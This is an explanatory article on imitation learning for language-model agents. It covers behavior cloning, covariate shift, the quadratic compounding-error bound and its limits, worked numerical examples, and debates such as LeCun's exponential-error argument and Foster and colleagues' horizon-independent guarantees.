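# Compounding errors and covariate shift when language-model agents are trained by imitation

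## What does it mean to clone an agent from expert trajectories?

Compounding error is a failure of systems that learn to act by copying an expert. One mistake puts the system in a situation the expert never reached, so its training didn't cover it and further mistakes become more likely. The problem came up early in work on self-driving vehicles and now affects language-model agents, which are large language models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools (a search command, a code editor, a web browser) and reading the results. Developers often build such an agent by recording a stronger model or a person doing many tasks, then training a weaker model to reproduce the recorded actions. This method is called behavior cloning. The model or person being copied is the expert, or "teacher" in many papers, and the model being trained is the student.

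### The agent loop

An agent reads everything that has happened in the task so far, writes an action, and receives an observation from its environment. This repeats until the agent issues a finish command or runs out of turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t \sim \mathrm{Env}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

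Here $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $o_t$ is the observation that follows, for example the printed contents of a file. An action includes the reasoning that the model writes down as well as the tool call. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; for a language-model agent, the policy is the model. The state is the task prompt, $x$, plus all earlier actions and observations:

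$$s_t = (x, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$$

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, and its number of turns, $T$, is the horizon. Horizons in software engineering are long. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts them at up to 80 turns for the harder bugs, and Li and colleagues allowed their agents up to 100.

Under this definition, two agents can have identical files on disk but be in different states because they took different actions to produce those files.

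### The cloning objective

A set of expert trajectories breaks down into pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the expert took in it. Behavior cloning adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make those actions as probable as possible. With $N$ such pairs, it minimizes the average loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_\theta(s^{(i)}, a^{(i)}), \qquad \ell_\theta(s, a) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

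The student's policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\ell_\theta$ is the cross-entropy loss. The expert's policy, $\pi_e$, chose every action in the pairs, and the states follow $d_{\pi_e}$, the distribution of states that the expert visits, averaged over the turns of a task. Since an action is a string of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss on it is a sum, in which $p_j$ is the probability that the student gave to the expert's token number $j$:

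$$\ell_\theta(s, a) = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_m)$$

A token adds about 0.1 to this sum if the student assigned it a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The training signal is therefore strongest for the expert choices to which the student assigned the lowest probability.

In the training objective, the expert supplies both the actions to predict and the states to predict them from, because its earlier actions produced every history in the data. Even within a single action, the student predicts each token from the expert's preceding tokens. The student therefore never has to continue from its own output during training, although it does so at every turn in use.

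### Which tokens count

Treating each turn as a separate training example would mean processing the same history repeatedly. Because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, one pass over a whole trajectory can cover all the expert's actions. Lauffer and colleagues train in this way and leave the environment's output out of the loss. With this technique, called loss masking, the model can still use the masked tokens as context but is not penalized for failing to predict them. Li and colleagues note that, with a suitable mask, training on the whole trajectory gives the same gradient as training on the separate examples. *SWE-World*, a 2026 paper on software agents, follows the usual practice, which it describes as training on the agent's thoughts and actions.

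One example is a bug from the training data of Lauffer and colleagues. Yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, accepted a single string of file patterns for its "ignore" setting but not a list. The opening of a simplified expert run on this bug would divide as follows.

| Part of the transcript | Content | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | Bug report: yamllint still checks files on the ignore list | No |
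| Turn 1, reasoning | Find where the code handles ignore patterns | Yes |
| Turn 1, tool call | Search the package for the word "ignore" | Yes |
| Turn 1, observation | Matching lines, several of them in config.py | No |
| Turn 2, reasoning | The setting is probably parsed in config.py | Yes |
| Turn 2, tool call | Open config.py | Yes |
| Turn 2, observation | The text of config.py | No |

The student learns to write the search command and to open config.py after seeing the results, but not to recite yamllint's source code.

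### Rejection sampling

Experts sometimes fail, and a student trained on their failed attempts may learn to make the same mistakes. The standard remedy is rejection sampling, which means running the expert on many tasks, checking each result automatically, and training only on the trajectories that pass. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that test whether software behaves as it should.

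*Marathoner* (2026), a recent example, used the open-weight model Kimi K3 as its expert. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The 40,820 trajectories that passed every unit test, roughly one for every four tasks in each harness, became the training data for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Li and colleagues had a similar yield on a smaller scale, keeping 684 trajectories from 2,338 tasks. Some pipelines filter in two stages. *SWE-World* first used rules to remove runs with invalid tool calls, timeouts or no final submission, then filtered the rest with a surrogate evaluation instead of unit tests.

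This filtering changes the training data but not the objective, so *FailForge* (2026) uses "filtered behavior cloning" as another name for the method.

A passing test is evidence about the end of a trajectory but only weak evidence about the turns before it. Lauffer and colleagues found runs, produced partly by a student and partly by an expert, in which the agent repeatedly read the same files and still passed because the task was easy enough. They added a crude filter that dropped any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or with 20 or more consecutive file reads. It removed 8.46% of the samples in their experiments with smaller models and 3.63% with larger ones.

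Rejection sampling also changes which mistakes appear in the student's training data. It removes runs in which the expert made a mistake and never recovered, but keeps those in which the expert recovered, so the filtered data can include some examples of recovery. These examples only cover the expert's mistakes, though, and a strong expert may make few of the mistakes a weaker student is prone to.

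### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

Researchers also use unit tests to grade the trained student. Much of the evidence on cloned coding agents consists of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent sees the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. To count as a solution, its patch must pass the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, without breaking any that already passed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to create the set, with three developers reviewing each problem, and that the screening removed 68.3% of them.

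That proved insufficient, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Its engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the rest of the set was not audited. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which means that these models had been trained on those tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

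The scores can still be used to compare training methods within one study, where the methods are applied to the same base model and evaluated on the same tests. Comparisons across studies are much less reliable. When Lauffer and colleagues re-ran another group's published model on their own setup, it scored 36.4% instead of the reported 40.2%, a gap as large as many of the gains reported for new methods in this field. The task sets also vary. Li and colleagues scored 466 of the 500 problems because the rest would not run on their system.

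In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains Research (2026) argued that rejection sampling wastes failed trajectories, many of which are partly correct. They had a second language model judge each step, then masked the loss on the erroneous steps while leaving those steps in the context. This trained the student to continue after an error without training it to make the error. Ordinary rejection sampling raised the share of solved problems by 2.4%, and the step-level version raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The difference is small, but it suggests that states containing mistakes are worth training on.

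### The wrong file at turn 6

Suppose a coding agent was trained on trajectories in which the expert always opened the right file. It is now fixing the yamllint bug, which is in config.py, but at turn 6 it opens linter.py.

At turn 7 the context contains linter.py and, probably, a sentence of the agent's own reasoning about why this file matters. No demonstration contains such a state, and the demonstrations may have taught the student a habit that fails in it, which is to edit whatever file is open. This habit works in training because the file the expert had just opened was always the one that needed the fix. The cloning loss cannot distinguish the habit from understanding the bug, since both predict the same actions in every state the expert visited. Testing the student on new expert trajectories would not expose the habit either, because the expert opens the right file in those too.

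This is covariate shift, a difference between the distribution of a model's inputs (its covariates) in training and in use. For a cloned agent, the inputs are states. Training draws them from $d_{\pi_e}$, while in use they come from $d_{\pi_\theta}$, the distribution that the student's own actions produce. The correct action in any given state stays the same, but the student reaches states for which it has no examples, so in the worst case its total error grows with the square of the horizon.

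Lauffer and colleagues identify two channels through which the shift occurs for a language-model agent, the context and the environment. The context changes first. Opening the wrong file altered nothing on disk, so at turn 7 the environment is exactly as the expert would have left it, but the state is already new because it includes the history. If the agent goes on to edit linter.py at turn 8, the environment changes too. The repository now contains a change that no expert made, and tests may begin to fail in unfamiliar ways.

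The two channels differ in how far an agent can undo the damage. One command can revert the bad edit and restore the repository, but the history will still contain the wrong file, the edit and the reversal. Unless the harness trims that history, the model will condition on it for the rest of the task. In the context channel, a student can also produce histories absent from the training data without making a mistake, by wording its reasoning differently from the expert or taking a different but sound approach.

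In a real run on the yamllint bug, for example, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on expert trajectories spent its first 29 turns paging through linter.py, cli.py and config.py in blocks of about 50 lines, then starting over on files it had already read. The faulty lines of config.py were among those it viewed, but it did not recognize them. According to Lauffer and colleagues, open-source models commonly fail to locate the bug in this way.

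### ALVINN and the driver who stayed in lane

The same gap in the data came up in work on one of the first cloned driving systems, ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in his 1988 conference paper *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated road images paired with the correct steering direction. He hoped to train later versions on a person's driving instead, but he already saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

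By 1991 Pomerleau had built that version. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he explains that the human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded a view from which the van needed to recover. He used software to make 14 synthetic views from each camera image by shifting it sideways in steps of 0.25 meters, seven to the left and seven to the right. The van appeared off center in each one, and the software adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit the new position. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

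Pomerleau's problem was easier than a coding agent's in two respects. First, the 1991 network steered from the current image alone, so past mistakes could affect it only through the environment, and a van that had returned to the center was back in a familiar state. Second, he could calculate the right correction, because the geometry of the road determines how a vehicle one meter off center should steer. When a coding agent has the wrong file open, no comparable formula gives the next action, so a person or a stronger model has to work it out.

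## Why can small errors grow with the square of the task's length?

Two decades after Pomerleau dealt with drift in a single vehicle, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad it can get in general, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a student disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, its total loss over $T$ turns can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$, because an early mistake can spoil all the turns that follow it. If each mistake affected only its own turn, the extra loss would be about $T\varepsilon$, which grows in proportion to the length of the task.

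### Deriving the bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result compactly. Each turn has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a turn that contributes nothing to the bug fix. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ turns, so it lies between 0 and $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the student chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the expert's states $d_{\pi_e}$. Then

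$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the expert works through a task, and at every turn we ask the student what it would do. Until their first disagreement, the student working alone would have produced the same run. Its first mistake therefore always happens in a state that the expert visits, and we know the student's error rate in those states.

Suppose this rate is the same at every turn. The chance that the student has made a mistake by turn $t$ is then at most the sum of the chances at each turn so far:

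$$P(\text{erred by turn } t) \le \underbrace{\varepsilon + \varepsilon + \dots + \varepsilon}_{t \text{ times}} = t\varepsilon$$

After the mistake the student may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and its error rate on the expert's states tells us nothing about how it will act there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining turn. The extra cost at turn $t$ is then at most $t\varepsilon$, and over the whole task it is at most

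$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This comes to $1{,}275\varepsilon$ for 50 turns and $5{,}050\varepsilon$ for 100, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the cost.

The theorem's bound, $T^2\varepsilon$, is roughly twice this sum because a student's mistakes need not be spread evenly across turns. If they all fall on the first turn, the error rate there can be as high as $T\varepsilon$ while the average over the task is still $\varepsilon$. With probability $T\varepsilon$, all $T$ turns are then at risk, which gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

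### Two examples that reach the quadratic rate

Suppose a repository has two branches, and a coding agent must choose one at turn 1 and cannot switch later. The student chooses the wrong branch with probability $T\varepsilon$ and copies the expert perfectly in every later state that the expert visits. If each turn on the wrong branch costs 1, the expected total is

$$J(\pi_\theta) = (1 - \varepsilon T)\,J(\pi_e) + T^2\varepsilon$$

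which is the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from the 2010 paper's own example. The first term covers the runs in which the student chose correctly and did as well as the expert. With 50 turns and an error rate of 0.001, the student takes the wrong branch in 5% of runs and wastes 2.5 turns on average, although it makes only 0.05 mistakes per run in the states the expert visits.

This example is a little artificial. To keep $\varepsilon$ fixed while the task gets longer, the choice at turn 1 has to get harder. An older example by Kääriäinen (2006), which Ross and colleagues also cite, avoids this. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, with error rate $\varepsilon$. In use it has to read its own last prediction instead, and the expected number of mistakes becomes

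$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula arises when a model has to repeat one bit forever. At each step the model copies the previous bit, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it flips the bit instead. After a flip, it copies the wrong bit until another flip corrects it. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 50 items, it makes 14.6 mistakes on average, compared with one if it always saw the correct previous item.

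### Cost, disagreement and repair

Ross and Bagnell add up costs turn by turn. This suits driving, where every second off the road adds to the harm, but most coding agents are graded only once, at the end. If a failed task has a total cost of 1 no matter how early the agent went wrong, the first half of the derivation is enough to show that the student's failure rate exceeds the expert's by at most $T\varepsilon$.

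The definition of $\varepsilon$ is also hard to apply to language-model agents. The total cost cannot exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, or 2% for a task of 50 turns. But an agent's action includes a passage of reasoning that the student will almost never reproduce word for word. If the student gives each token of a 200-token action a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the whole action less than once in a billion attempts. If every difference in wording counts as an error, the student's error rate is close to 1. The theorem is useful for agents only if $\varepsilon$ counts just the differences that matter to the rest of the task, and that number cannot be determined from the training loss.

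The assumption about recovery matters most. The derivation charges the student for every turn after its first mistake, as if it could never get back. Ross and colleagues relax this in a second theorem:

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When nobody can undo the action, as with the branch at turn 1, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost can again grow with the square of $T$. If the expert could repair the damage within a few turns, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$.

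There is a catch, though. In this second theorem, $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate in the states that the student itself reaches. It is not enough that a repair exists, since the student must also know how to make it, and behavior cloning doesn't ensure that. (DAgger, a method that a later section covers, collects the expert's answers in those states for this reason.)

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. In recordings of human driving, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A car trained on these recordings learns to rely on that pattern. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, even though a human driver could easily correct the mistake by lifting a foot off the pedal.

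Spencer and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth in error is unavoidable without further access to the expert when the student cannot match the expert exactly, however much data it gets, and also reaches states that the expert never visits. They derive a milder bound for cases where the expert visits every state at least occasionally.

Li and colleagues apply the quadratic worst case to language-model agents. A mistake stays in such an agent's history, but the agent can still recover from it. The model may handle an unfamiliar history much as it would a familiar one, for instance by closing the wrong file and searching again. How often it does so has to be measured, and it strongly affects the total error.

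### A chain with two states

A simple model shows how large. Call the agent "on course" when its prospects are about as good as they would be from a state the expert visits, and "off course" otherwise. At each turn an agent that is on course leaves with probability $q$, and one that is off course returns with probability $r$. If $b_t$ is the probability of being off course at turn $t$, with $b_0 = 0$, then

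$$b_t = (1-r)\,b_{t-1} + q\,(1 - b_{t-1})$$

The expected number of turns off course is the sum of $b_t$ over the task. Let $q$ be 0.02.

If the agent never returns, it is still on course at turn $t$ only if it has avoided leaving $t$ times in a row, so $b_t = 1 - 0.98^t$. Adding up the geometric series gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}(1-0.98^t) = 50 - \frac{0.98}{0.02}\,(1-0.98^{50}) = 50 - 49 \times 0.636 \approx 18.8$$

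$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.98^t) = 100 - 49 \times 0.867 \approx 57.5$$

The task is twice as long and the loss is about three times as large.

Now let the agent return with probability 0.5. The recursion becomes $b_t = 0.02 + 0.48\,b_{t-1}$. The chance of being off course is 2.0% at turn 1, 3.0% at turn 2 and 3.4% at turn 3, and it soon levels off at $0.02/0.52$, or 3.85%. In closed form, $b_t = 0.0385\,(1 - 0.48^t)$, and the powers of 0.48 add up to about 0.92. So the totals are

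$$0.0385 \times (50 - 0.92) \approx 1.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.0385 \times (100 - 0.92) \approx 3.8$$

This time doubling the length only doubles the loss. The table adds other lengths, a slower rate of return, and the worst case from the theorem with $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

| Length of task (turns) | Turns off course, never returns | Turns off course, returns with probability 0.1 | Turns off course, returns with probability 0.5 | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
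|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 50 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 200 |
| 200 | 151.9 | 32.1 | 7.7 | 800 |

The total error is roughly the number of departures multiplied by how long each one lasts. If an agent can return, it may leave many times, roughly in proportion to the length of the task. With a 0.5 probability of returning on each turn, each departure lasts two turns on average, however long the task is. An agent that never returns can leave only once, but a longer task makes that departure more likely and also leaves more turns for it to affect, so the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

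Even without recovery, the growth is close to quadratic only while the agent is likely to finish the task without leaving the course. Once the agent is lost, further errors do no more harm. Beyond a few hundred turns, nearly the whole task is wasted, so each added turn increases the first column by about one turn. The worst case in the last column is no longer informative at that length, since it already equals the length of the task at 50 turns.

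Testing agents on short tasks reveals very little about whether they can recover. In the column for a return probability of 0.1, the agent spends 0.8 turns off course in a 10-turn task, which is hard to tell apart from the 1.0 for an agent that never recovers. In a 200-turn task, the two agents spend 32 and 152 turns off course, respectively.

The chain's rates are constant, which is unlikely to be true of real agents. An agent that has been lost for 20 turns may be harder to bring back than one that just opened the wrong file.

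### When any error is fatal

Discussions of language models often use an even simpler model, in which any error means the agent fails the whole task. With accuracy $p$ per turn, the probability of success after $t$ turns is $p^t$. This is the two-state chain with $r = 0$, graded once at the end instead of by the number of wasted turns.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the model to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

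$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At an accuracy of 0.98, the success rate falls to one half after $0.693/0.0202$, or about 34, turns. At 0.99, it takes $0.693/0.01005$, or about 69, turns. Raising the accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the task length because it halves the error rate, and for small error rates the length is close to $0.69/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. For a success rate of 80%, the task can be only 11 turns long at an accuracy of 0.98 and 22 at 0.99.

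Sinha and colleagues draw an encouraging conclusion from this formula, which people usually cite as bad news. To double the task length again, a model only needs to raise its accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995, and the next doubling takes 0.9975. Progress that seems to be slowing on short tests could therefore still steadily lengthen the tasks that models can finish. They offer the formula only as an illustration. They say that it assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, and that real models can break both assumptions.

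Self-correction affects the success rate far more than one percentage point of accuracy does. At 0.98 accuracy per turn, an agent that fails if it makes any error completes a 50-turn task 36% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent can recover from errors and succeeds if it is on course at turn 50. If it has a 0.1 probability of getting back on course at each turn after an error, it succeeds 83% of the time. If that probability is 0.5, it succeeds 96% of the time. In both cases, its chance of making an error while on course is still 2% per turn.

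### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

The best-known use of the $p^t$ model is an argument by Yann LeCun that today's language models have no future. These models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and choose each token in the light of those before it. In slides for a seminar at New York University, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, lets $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

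$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

He concludes that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had already used the slide in a March 2024 deck (LeCun).

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. An agent that writes 100 tokens a turn for 80 turns produces 8,000 tokens. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would finish without an error about once in 3,000 attempts.

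Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent of one another, and that no error can be repaired. LeCun concedes part of this, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The claim that errors are permanent is the weaker point, and whether it holds depends on what counts as an error. LeCun's slide pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as one subtree. If no continuation can reach a correct answer after leaving the subtree, errors are permanent by definition. But then $e$ is the rate of fatal errors, which may be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes. A model that writes a wrong step, notices it and redoes the calculation has not left the subtree, provided that grading is based on the final result. *Beyond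 Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this argument and describes mid-answer self-correction as routine. If $e$ is instead the rate of ordinary mistakes, the formula assumes that models cannot correct themselves, so it is not evidence that they can't.

Even when an agent can recover from most mistakes, its success rate still decays exponentially toward zero as the task gets longer. Suppose it makes a mistake in 2% of its turns and cannot recover from one mistake in ten. Its success rate over 50 turns is $0.998^{50}$, or 90%, and it falls to one half after about 346 turns, compared with 34 if every mistake were fatal. LeCun's conclusion holds only if the fatal error rate is too high for useful work, and his formula cannot establish that it is.

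*Beyond Exponential Decay* also questions the constant error rate. It argues that grammar and context nearly determine most tokens, and that most of the risk comes from a small number of key tokens. But having fewer risky tokens does not necessarily raise the success rate. Ten key tokens with an error rate of 10% each give a success rate of 35%, about the same as the 37% for a hundred tokens at 1%. The success rate decays more slowly only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and an agent's task may well require new decisions at a steady pace.

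LeCun has answered the objection about recovery. Fridman asked him whether a model might be drawn toward the truth, since the training data should represent it well. LeCun said no, arguing that training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and that a model will produce nonsense outside that fraction. This claim about covariate shift implies that the return probability is close to zero in unfamiliar states. It has much more substance than the formula, but it is a prediction about how models behave, which experiments can check. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this prediction, arguing that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

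Theorists still assume that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and gives the number of failed tests as a possible measure of error for code. This assumption may be reasonable for a program written in one pass, but it fits poorly with an agent that runs the tests, sees a failure and edits the file again, because those edits can reduce the number of failed tests.

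Miranda proposes to settle the question by plotting success against task length for models that work with an automatic checker, and seeing whether the $p^t$ curve or a two-state chain with recovery fits better. The post reports no results. According to *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Liu and Meng (2026) already use such a chain for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. Its two parameters are the rate at which a revision corrects a wrong answer (corresponding to $r$) and the rate at which it spoils a right one (corresponding to $q$).

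## When does the quadratic penalty not apply?

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound gives the most damage a known error rate can do, but developers usually need to know how many demonstrations to collect and whether longer tasks require more. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) addresses this question and shows that plain cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty if the student can represent the expert.

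### Cloning fits whole trajectories

Their result depends on the log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss $\ell_\theta$ of the cloning objective. Older analyses counted the turns on which student and expert disagree. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, which ties the log loss to the probability that the student, acting alone, would produce a whole trajectory $\tau$:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Env}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

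The second product describes the environment and does not depend on the student's weights. Minimizing the turn-by-turn cloning loss therefore maximizes the probability of the complete expert trajectories, so training fits a distribution over whole trajectories.

Foster and colleagues measure the fit with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common:

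$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ its size. If the expert's policy belongs to $\Pi$, then after training on $n$ expert trajectories, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P_\theta, P_e) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of demonstrations needed to rule out a policy that disagrees with the expert in a given fraction of runs does not depend on the length of the task. Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, and a candidate policy disagrees with it somewhere in 10% of runs. The chance that none of 100 demonstrations shows a disagreement is $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000, whether each run lasts 10 turns or 1,000.

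The distance then limits the extra cost. If $R$ is the most that a whole task can cost, then for the same kind of expert

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) \le 4R \cdot D_H^2(P_\theta, P_e) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Like the derivation of the quadratic bound, the proof uses the fact that the student and expert produce the same run until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the expert's runs are enough to estimate it. A run without a disagreement adds nothing to the performance gap between student and expert, and a run with one adds at most $R$.

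With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, pass/fail grading ($R = 1$) and $\delta = 0.05$, the student's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whatever the task's length. This is consistent with the earlier two-branch example, in which the student took the wrong branch in a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of its runs. More demonstrations reduce the product $T\varepsilon$ as a whole, so for a given number of demonstrations, $\varepsilon$ is smaller for longer tasks.

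The bound is too loose to give a useful number for a real language model. The student in *Marathoner* has about 9 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about $10^{11}$, which 40,820 trajectories cannot bring below 1. The theorem is still useful as a claim about scaling, because it shows that under its conditions, length alone does not make cloning harder.

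### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee requires a limit $R$ on the total cost, as well as an expert that lies within $\Pi$. If a failed task costs 1 however it fails, then $R = 1$ and the guarantee does not depend on the task's length $T$. If every wasted turn costs 1, then $R = T$ and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, which is still far better than $T^2$.

The student must also share its parameters across turns, so that $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with the length of the task. Suppose a policy instead uses a separate lookup table for each turn. Every table will lack entries for some states that the demonstrations missed, and a longer task has more tables. The number of missing entries therefore grows with $T$, and each one can cause errors on up to $T$ turns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) proved, as Foster and colleagues report,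 that no method can beat quadratic growth for such policies from demonstrations alone, although growth can be linear if an expert answers questions during training and mistakes are repairable. A transformer applies the same weights at every turn, so what it learns from turn 3 also applies at turn 30, and this lower bound does not carry over to it directly.

Language-model experts also sample their actions, so they do not always act the same way in the same state. For such experts Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the extra cost is at most

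$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$, which is never more than $R^2$, measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. Halving the first term takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas twice as many would do for a predictable expert. Under pass/fail grading, length still plays no part. If costs add up turn by turn, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ after all. But that holds even for a student that can consult the expert at every turn, so drift is not the cause.

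### The argument against asking the expert

Foster and colleagues argue that, under their conditions, consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, helps less than researchers had thought. They construct an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which no mistake loses more than one unit of reward if the expert takes over afterwards. Even there, every learning method falls short of the expert's total reward by at least about $T/n$ in the worst case, whether or not it can consult the expert, and log-loss cloning already achieves that rate.

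The result rules out a general advantage for students that can consult the expert, but they can still have an advantage on particular problems. In one two-step counterexample, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and its second is easy to learn. A cloned student needs a great many demonstrations to reproduce the pattern. A student that can consult the expert may get the first step wrong but learn, after a handful of episodes, to correct it at the second. Something similar could happen with a coding agent, since an expert's choice of search terms may be hard to imitate while the right response to a failed search is fairly simple.

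Foster and colleagues also tested whether the gap between student and expert grows with the horizon in practice. They gave each student the same architecture as its expert, so that it could represent the expert, and scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. They then varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider. As the horizon grew, the gap stayed about the same in the walking task and shrank slightly in Beamrider.

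In their language task, by contrast, a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets of three kinds in the right order, and the gap to the expert grew with the length of the sequence. They attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences require a more complex policy. As evidence, they point out that the combined size of the expert's weights rose with the horizon, though this is only a rough proxy for complexity. Bracket matching is still a better comparison for software agents than walking is, because a bug that takes 100 turns to fix is usually harder than one that takes 10, whereas walking for 500 steps repeats what the first 50 required.

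### A student too small for its expert

The condition that the expert lies within $\Pi$ is the one that a weaker student is most likely to break. Suppose training can choose between only two students. Student A does exactly what the expert does on 99% of tasks, but on the remaining 1% it gives each expert action a probability of just 0.1. Student B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.98 at every turn of every task. Their average losses per turn are

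$$\text{A: } 0.01 \times (-\ln 0.1) = 0.0230 \qquad \text{B: } -\ln 0.98 = 0.0202$$

Cloning selects B. B follows the expert throughout in $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, of its 50-turn runs and in 13% of its 100-turn runs. A does so in 99% of runs at either length. More demonstrations would not change the selection, because B's true loss is lower. The log loss penalizes A heavily for a few tasks that it gets badly wrong, and penalizes B only slightly for a small risk of error at every turn.

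Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyze this situation, which statisticians call misspecification. They compare the trained student with the best student available in $\Pi$:

$$D_H^2(P_\theta, P_e) \le C_{\text{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(P_\pi, P_e) + \text{(an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}$$

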